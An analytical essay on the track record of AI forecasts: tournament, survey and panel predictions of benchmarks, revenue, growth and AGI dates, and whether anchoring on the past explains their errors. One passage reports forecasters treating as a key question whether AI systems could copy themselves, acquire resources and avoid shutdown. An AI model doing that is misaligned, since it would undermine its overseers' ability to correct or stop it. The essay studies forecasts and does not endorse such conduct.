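Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four questions, and the superforecasters' were lower every time. The olympiad result alone was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. For all four results together, the ratio would be about 65 if the questions were independent, but better language models raised all four results, so the fair ratio is somewhere between 3.7 and 65.

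The first sign that the superforecasters were underestimating AI progress appeared while the tournament was still running. Steinhardt notes that in the opening round their 95th-percentile forecast for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was only 55 per cent, at about the time that Google's model reached 50 per cent. They raised the forecast in the final round, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a reason not to underestimate further progress, but the final forecasts were still too low.

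The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air were 0.32 million tonnes a year among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general reluctance to expect change cannot explain both sets of errors.

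Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. It may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

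The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Relying on the past therefore worked well for most of the tournament's questions. It would have worked badly for the AI tests, where predicting no change would have missed every increase, but a forecaster in 2022 had to identify such exceptions in advance.

The Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust. It found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, so the results did not resolve the long-run disagreement. The test was also weak, because only a few of the questions concerned AI and a forecaster could score well by being right about nuclear weapons and hydrogen. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed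 by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some later forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked respondents to predict the best AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. Respondents were also about right on a test of AI research engineering. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they expected 62 per cent, which was 20 points too low. On simple computer tasks, they expected 60 per cent. Epoch AI called that forecast fairly close when it believed the result was 66.3 per cent, but later corrected the result to 72.6 per cent, which doubled the error.

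The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better source for tracking how forecasts change. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In a wave that ended in December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

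Models reached the forecast for 2030 almost at once, but the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 per cent means five correct answers. When the Institute asked the question, the best models had solved only one problem each, but these were different problems, three in total. A gain from three problems to five is much less dramatic than a gain from one to five. The forecast was still too low, because the question will resolve at 33 per cent or higher whatever later models score.

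In April and May 2026, LEAP asked what METR's longest time horizon would be by the end of the year, at 80 per cent reliability instead of 50. METR's chart then showed 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

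The experts' answer implies that time horizons would double about every seven months from the date of the survey, about half the rate METR had measured since 2024. Asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at this reliability, superforecasters on the same panel said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. The superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts in 2022, but on this question they expected faster progress.

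In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. He also reports his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but the best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent in September 2026. His forecast for METR's 80 per cent horizon, six hours by the end of 2026, was higher than most and seemed on track in October.

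In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the median in Todd's first forecast for the end of 2026, even though the survey's respondents had less information and a shorter period to predict. Forecasts of the same test can evidently differ a great deal depending on who makes them and how they approach the question. Todd also gives the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 as 53 per cent, while the Institute gives it as 33 per cent, perhaps because the set of problems changes. Both figures are far above the experts' forecast.

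Mathematics has produced the largest surprise. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve one of the most important unsolved problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to verify it, but Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of lesser open problems. He had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

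These misses overlap because FrontierMath, the olympiad and the Millennium problem all concern mathematics, where a computer or an expert can check an answer. A forecaster who failed to foresee progress in that one field would get all three wrong. Forecasts of less easily checked achievements are harder to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that a January forecast of AI time horizons had proved too conservative by early March. A second forecast, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, also seemed to have been disproved, but the case looked more ambiguous on closer inspection.

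The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cites a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal competition for the first time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters still scored slightly higher than a team of the ten best AI systems, but the gap was well within the range of chance. It was 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Cowen's estimate looks much more accurate than Silver's.

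### Dates for human-level AI

The forecasts that attract most attention give a date for AI that can do everything people can. They cannot yet be checked against an outcome, but there is a record of how the dates have changed. Since 2016 AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading conferences when there will be a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the median dates as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024.

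The forecast date barely changed in the first six years, then moved 17 years earlier in about two years. Each survey drew a new sample, but a change in who answered is unlikely to explain the whole shift. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, found that most groups had responded at similar rates. In the latest survey, 10 per cent of those invited replied, and its organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

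The wording of the question affects the forecast more than the year in which it is asked. In 2024, researchers gave a median date of 2098 for machines being able to take over every occupation, 56 years later than their date for machines that outperform people at every task. The two descriptions sound almost alike, and the organisers cannot fully explain the gap. Sarma and colleagues note that the date for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023. Forecasters therefore have better grounds for trusting the direction of movement in these surveys than for trusting either date.

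Metaculus forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for the site's definitions of AGI, including one that requires robotics, had fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or around 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has the stricter definition. The stricter forecast seems to have moved about two years later while test scores were rising quickly.

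LEAP's dates are later. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The standard is demanding, and the outcome also depends on what panellists will later believe. The Institute revised an earlier LEAP report after readers pointed out that it had treated answers to a question of this kind as plain probabilities.

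### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group that included Lifland, from Steinhardt's first contest, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming during 2027 and then speed up AI research itself. The group thought this was the most likely course of events, though their median forecast was later.

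The authors have since compared the scenario with events and, Todd reports, found that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it projected. Over the 18 months to October 2026, that would put the world two to five months behind the scenario. If the same pace continued, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. The scenario overestimated the speed of progress, but by less than most other forecasts in this period underestimated it.

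The scenario's parts differed widely in accuracy, which an average of this kind does not show. The scenario underestimated revenue and greatly overestimated the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the scenario's original chart projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. In its November 2026 update, METR estimated that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The forecast was therefore several times too high, even on the kind of test it referred to.

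Naam's main comparison is with work inside AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often AI succeeded at its researchers' own tasks. Google followed with a similar chart, and OpenAI released more detail in November. AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that took a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from AI models' general test scores were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times too long. The task lengths projected in the original *AI 2027* chart were more than 100 times too long.

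Part of that gap comes from how people measure time. METR counts the hours that a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who knows the system may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten leaves roughly threefold and fourfold gaps. If horizons double every four months, AI would close those gaps in seven or eight months, compared with about 20 months without the adjustment.

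Both calculations assume that performance on real work improves as fast as performance on tests. Naam disputes this, citing the slow growth in OpenAI's internal figure from June to October, though four months of data from one company is too little to show whether he is right. If he is, the delay between a test result and its practical use is getting longer, and forecasters who underestimated test scores may have been more accurate about real research work.

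The *AI 2027* team has moved its forecast dates in both directions. In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland changed his model in response to criticism, which noticeably lengthened his timeline for AI that could do all of a leading company's coding, according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). Early in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 for a similar milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change partly to new METR data, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

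Todd thinks leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers would have done well to interpret a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. This rule is generous, since it counts a forecast as nearly right even if the event took three times as long as predicted, but most of the other groups he scored underestimated the pace of progress.

### Revenue, work and the wider economy

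Forecasts of AI companies' income have mostly been too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

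Use of AI at work also grew slightly faster than expected. Most LEAP forecasters thought workers would be using AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. People who assumed continuity were right about this, even though many of them had been wrong about test scores and revenue. This is a reason not to treat rapid progress on a test as a forecast of rapid change everywhere else. It is weak evidence about the 2030s, because effects on output could lag behind capability by years.

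Other economic forecasts cannot be checked yet. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The median expert also expected recent graduates and other beginners to make up about 7 per cent of new hires at big technology companies through 2040. Panellists have slightly raised their expectations of AI's overall importance. On a ten-point scale of technological impact, where 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, the average expert forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

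### Catastrophic harm

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent. The year before, the median was 5 per cent. The average was higher, at about 18 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Roughly a quarter of respondents said 25 per cent or more.

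People who have studied AI risk at length still disagree widely about how large it is. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views and asked them to look for the sources of their disagreement. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

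Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement between the concerned group and the sceptics. A 20 per cent risk spread evenly over about 75 years is 0.3 per cent a year, so even the concerned group would put the chance of ten years without a catastrophe at about 97 per cent. Ten such years would favour the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03. The participants therefore looked for questions that will resolve by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds.

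The superforecasters' errors on the AI tests are a reason to doubt any low estimate of risk that depends on AI remaining weak for a long time. They do not prove that the risk is high. A sceptic may expect AI to become highly capable and still expect people to keep control of it, and the test scores are no evidence against the second belief.

The table sets the main forecasts beside the outcomes known by late 2026.

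| Who forecast, and when | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold (superforecasters; experts) | 2.3%; 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Survey reviewed by Epoch AI | Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
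| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet validated |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Length of coding tasks, late 2026 | Months | About a working week on METR's tests |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
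| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | Open |
| **Economic effect** | | | |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic's annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Largest AI company's annual revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Most forecasters | Large effect on output and jobs by late 2026 | No | None so far, according to Todd |
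| **Harm** | | | |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of human power | 10% | Open |
| Concerned experts; sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20%; 0.12% | Open |

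## Whether anchoring explains the errors about AI

Most forecasts of AI test scores were too low, as anchoring on a past regime would predict. But the low forecasts could also be explained by forecasters knowing little about AI, misreading the questions or having bad luck. To tell these explanations apart, we need evidence that only one of them would predict.

### What anchoring predicts

If forecasters anchor on a past regime, their errors should lean towards the old trend. The errors should be larger among people who habitually start from base rates, such as superforecasters. Anchored forecasters should correct themselves slowly after a surprise, and they should cite history when they explain their numbers. Their forecasts should also change when someone gives them a different historical comparison. This last prediction is the most useful, because the other four could also be true of people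 who weighed the past sensibly and were unlucky.

At least five other explanations could account for low forecasts.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Forecasters knew little about AI | Specialists make much smaller errors, and other people improve as they learn |
| Investment grew unexpectedly | Forecasts are accurate once people know how much computing power developers will have |
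| Questions or software distorted the answers | The same people contradict themselves when the wording changes |
| Reviewers picked the tests that moved fastest | Errors balance out across all tests, including the slow ones |
| One surprise affected many questions | The misses come together, and later forecasts are accurate |

Several of these may be true at once. Someone might underestimate investment, for example, because they anchored on past budgets.

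### Which way the errors went

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated four AI results but were too optimistic about climate technology. To explain the AI errors, anchoring would have to affect forecasts of AI much more than forecasts of climate technology.

The four results are also a biased sample, because all of them happened. A forecaster who correctly gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 40 milestones will look far too cautious on the four or so that occur. A fair test would also count the AI milestones that forecasters expected but that never happened.

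The four results reflect worse on the superforecasters if the questions were independent than if they were closely linked. If we treat the group's figures as one person's forecasts and the questions as independent, the chance of all four results was about 1 in 32,000, which would discredit almost any forecaster. If a single cause drove all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3 per cent, the figure for the least likely result, and even a good forecaster will occasionally see a result that unlikely.

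If a single surprise had caused the errors, later forecasts should have been about right. The forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exact, but forecasts of programming scores, time horizons and revenue were still too low in 2026. These repeated misses are evidence against a single surprise. Anchoring could explain them, but so could a persistent failure to foresee how much companies would invest.

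On the tournament's question about investment, superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and experts expected $65 million. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, thought both figures would prove too low, especially the superforecasters', according to Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

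Forecasters who extended the trend in spending would have given much higher figures. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, quotes a team that considered doing so. The team noted that the trend implied spending of $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the budget of even the biggest companies. It was right that spending could not grow so fast for so long, but this was an argument for departing from the recent trend. If that argument contributed to the low forecasts, anchoring on the trend was not the cause.

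### Whether superforecasters were more anchored

Superforecasters gave the four AI results lower probabilities than the experts did, as we would expect if they were anchoring on past rates. But they knew less about AI, which could also explain the gap. Comparing AI specialists who start from base rates with equally knowledgeable ones who don't would separate the two explanations, but the tournament did not include this comparison. A lack of expertise cannot fully explain the errors, because the experts' forecasts were also low.

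The tournament also asked about the risk of extinction by 2100. For natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record, superforecasters and experts gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004 per cent. For AI, the specialists said 3 per cent and the superforecasters 0.38 per cent. For nuclear war, the figures were 0.5 and 0.07 per cent. The two groups therefore disagreed most where the record contains no case to count. Superforecasters may have been too reassured by the lack of past cases. Another possible explanation is that people who are unusually worried about AI or nuclear war are more likely to make a career of studying it.

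Some of the gaps between the groups depend on very few people. The tournament's organisers asked for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. Five AI specialists gave a median of 25 per cent, against about 3 per cent for superforecasters. When the organisers repeated the question in a survey after the tournament, 23 AI specialists gave a median of 5 per cent, while the superforecasters' median stayed at about 3 per cent. The gap shrank from ninefold to less than twofold, although the two results are not strictly comparable because the organisers didn't pay for accuracy or let people work together in the later survey.

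The ranking of the groups can also change. In 2026, superforecasters on the Institute's LEAP panel expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier errors. If so, their use of base rates did not prevent them from correcting their forecasts.

### The reasons forecasters gave in 2022

The tournament's teams had to write down their main arguments. Those who expected advanced AI soon cited impressive new language and image models, and the scaling hypothesis, the idea that more computing power and data would be enough without any new theory. Those who expected it later thought scaling would stop working and researchers would need a breakthrough. They also argued that AI has no data from which to learn most human behaviour, and that regulation or a war could slow the work.

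One team traced its main disagreement to whether people projected from the past year or two or took "the long view", which covered about 75 years of AI research and many failed predictions of rapid success. Each side could accuse the other of anchoring, those with early dates on two exciting years and their opponents on 75 years of disappointment. They disagreed, in effect, about whether a regime shift had happened. The recent past turned out to be the better guide to test scores, but a forecaster in 2022 could not have known that from the record alone.

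The forecasters knew that AI had already surprised people. One team noted that Metaculus's date for "weak AGI" had moved six years closer during 2022, and another noted that researchers had been reaching milestones faster than expected. Their forecasts were still too low, either because they gave these surprises too little weight or because they had good reasons to doubt that the surprises would continue. As the urn experiments show, the right response depends on how often regimes change, and the teams had no agreed figure for that.

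Forecasters who cite history may not have used it to arrive at their forecast. People can start with a hunch and look for reasons afterwards, as sceptics say leaders do with historical analogies. The rationales show which arguments people found respectable, but not how much each argument changed a forecast.

The way the questions defined "advanced AI" may also explain some of the late dates. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, and experts 2046. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour conversation test with hostile judges, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. One team pointed out that nobody was likely to build a system with exactly those four skills. The criteria might not be met until a much more capable system happened to have them all, and even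 then its developers might not bother with the game.

Other answers were inconsistent. In the survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.8 per cent that annual world growth would exceed 15 per cent by 2070. They gave a lower probability, 3 per cent, to such growth by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. About 26 per cent of superforecasters thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2070, yet about 38 per cent agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent. Because their answers changed this much with the wording, they are weak evidence that the forecasters were firmly anchored to any one past regime.

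### Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk

The Forecasting Research Institute brought the 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts together online in April and May 2023. It published the findings in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises them.

Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. So unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments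 does not explain the gap.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. They thought that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI and that society would respond to the danger as it grew. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. If each of five steps is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only 33 per cent likely, and a weak step is easy to overlook.

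The concerned group started by comparing AI to a more intelligent species, whose arrival has often led to the extinction of others. In its view, humanity will be in grave danger once AI is much more capable than people, no matter how calm the preceding centuries were. The group also thought AI systems were more likely to develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and was less confident that society would react in time.

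The Institute describes the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on slow change. The researchers inferred this from the discussions and did not measure how strongly the assumption affected anyone's forecast. The concerned group also began with past cases but chose different ones, so the two sides disagreed about the reference class as well as how much weight to give theory.

The sceptics expected AI to break with the past eventually. They gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being.

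The two groups disagreed mainly about pace. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Anchoring on slow change could explain why the sceptics expected centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that dominates events. Some sceptics gave other reasons, such as the need for physical as well as mental abilities and a long tail of tasks that would still require people.

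One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing their disagreement by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer could be expected to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1 per cent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. They were therefore prepared to raise their estimate tenfold if they saw a demonstration, though they might not do so in practice.

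### Growth forecasts that assume rapid progress

A forecaster can expect slow economic change because they think AI will improve slowly or because they think the economy will be slow to use it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to assume a level of AI progress and then predict American economic growth, to separate these two reasons. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, and 38 superforecasters, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

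In the "rapid" scenario, AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance. The table gives the median forecasts of average yearly growth, which was 2.4 per cent in the five years to 2025.

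| Group | 2025–29, overall forecast | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall forecast | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Even if machines surpassed people at most tasks, the median economist expected growth in the late 2040s to be slower than the average of about 4 per cent during the American boom of 1951 to 1973. No group's median came near the 30 per cent a year that some writers have discussed. Individual views varied far more, and at least a quarter of the AI experts forecast 10 per cent or more for the late 2040s. One superforecaster, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49 per cent chance and predicted growth of 32 per cent a year from 2030 to 2050. That rate would make the economy about 260 times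 as large in 20 years, compared with a doubling at 3.5 per cent.

There are good economic reasons for a modest forecast. Economists cited the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to have a measurable effect on productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars, and the possibility that rapid AI progress would cause unrest or a catastrophe. The information technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its workers and equipment. The economists' overall forecast implies that AI will add about half as much by 2030 and a similar amount by 2050.

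Their answers were also consistent with one another. In the rapid scenario, they expected output per hour to grow by 4.0 per cent a year in the late 2040s, and the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 59.3 per cent in 2030 to 55.0 per cent in 2050, or by about 0.4 per cent a year. Before allowing for population growth, that implies economic growth of about 3.6 per cent a year, close to the 3.5 per cent they gave. But people who all started from the same historical growth rate could also give consistent answers that were all too low.

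One way to judge the forecast is by the share of work it implies AI will take over. In the economists' rapid scenario, the economy in 2050 would be about 25 per cent larger than in their overall forecast. Suppose that every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, and that workers move to other tasks when AI takes over their own. If AI did a fifth of all work at no cost, each product would need only four-fifths as much human work, and output would rise by 25 per cent. The economists also expected fewer people to be working in the rapid scenario, which raises the required share to about a quarter.

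That share is in addition to any effect of AI already included in the overall forecast, but it still seems low for machines that surpass people at most tasks, cost no more and have been available for about 20 years. Laws, slow construction or a preference for human service could keep the figure low. Economists who expect such limits have a sound argument for 3.5 per cent, but those who chose it because growth has never been much higher may be anchoring.

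Participants' written reasons do not show which group is larger. Karger and colleagues report that historical growth trends were the superforecasters' main reason and were not among the top reasons in any other group of participants, but they also list the importance of those trends among the economists' most frequent themes. All participants saw historical data and a reminder that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI, so some may have mentioned these things because they had just read about them.

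The superforecasters predicted higher growth under rapid progress than the economists did, and they gave more weight to growth above 10 per cent. If reliance on base rates were the main cause of low forecasts, we would expect the opposite.

Better forecasts of AI's abilities might not bring the economists much closer together. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the study's finding that only 5.2 per cent of the variance lies between the scenarios. Most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy. If the finding is right, someone who misjudged AI's test scores could still forecast growth correctly. But the calculation has weaknesses. People may have pictured the same scenario differently, and between 11 and 21 per cent of the economists' answers, depending on the question, could not be turned into consistent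 probabilities.

### What went wrong in Biological Anchors

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra made one of the most influential forecasts of AGI. Her report, known as Biological Anchors, estimated how much computing power it would take to train AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain. It then estimated when developers would have that much. Its forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this now looks about 20 years too late, although nobody can check the date until AGI arrives.

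The model's inputs are easier to check. Astral Codex Ten compares them with later data from Epoch AI, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra's estimates of how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper were close. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent.

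Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition. It found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a leading system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68 per cent a year. Cotra wrote that she had used such past halving times as "anchoring points" and then lengthened them, because she expected slower progress on a broad ability such as general intelligence than on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to beat. Her figure of 30 per cent a year corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months, but the true halving time was under eight months.

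Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction and would have been closer if she had not adjusted at all, so this is not a textbook case of anchoring, in which people adjust too little. Suppose that AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computing power as developers have now, and that raw computing power grows 3.6-fold a year. Reaching AGI would then take 18 years with efficiency gains of 30 per cent a year, 15 years at the past rate of 68 per cent, and 12 years at 200 per cent.

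Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements in matching AlexNet, while the most advanced AI still had a lot of room for improvement. Later studies found that the measured rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra therefore used a poor reference class, and her reasonable-sounding correction took her further from the truth. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

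When the tournament's organisers ran the same model with Cotra's estimate of the computing power required but superforecasters' figures for several other inputs, the chance that developers would have enough computing power by 2050 fell from about 46 to 20 per cent. The superforecasters might not accept the model, so this is not their own forecast of AGI. But it shows that people who agree about what AGI requires can arrive at very different dates because they disagree about quantities such as prices and budgets. More recent data can correct errors of this kind, whatever caused them.

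### What happens when the comparison changes

The strongest evidence that comparisons can change AI forecasts comes from a survey of the public that Karger described to Rodriguez. Several hundred people recruited online first gave a median estimate of 2 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed them eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, gave them no new information about AI, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop.

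In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely events from the list. Several people then chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have been using the list as an anchor, or have wanted to say "extremely unlikely" and taken the nearest available number. Many people have little sense of the difference between 2 per cent and one in a million, because they rarely need to think about either.

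A comparison can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger thought the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. Unlike estimates of human extinction, though, estimates of deaths from lightning and stings can be checked against past records.

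The public survey did not directly test anchoring on a past regime. The list contained probabilities, not a history of AI or technology. Karger did not say whether the researchers had randomly assigned people to different lists, and as of 2024 they had not tried the method on experts or superforecasters. The survey also asked about extinction, and nobody can say which answer was closer to the truth.

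Wording affects specialists' forecasts too. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the dates for "every task" and "every occupation" are 56 years apart. But the change in wording changes the event being forecast, not the historical comparison, so the gap shows that the dates are sensitive to wording without showing that anchoring on the past pushes them later.

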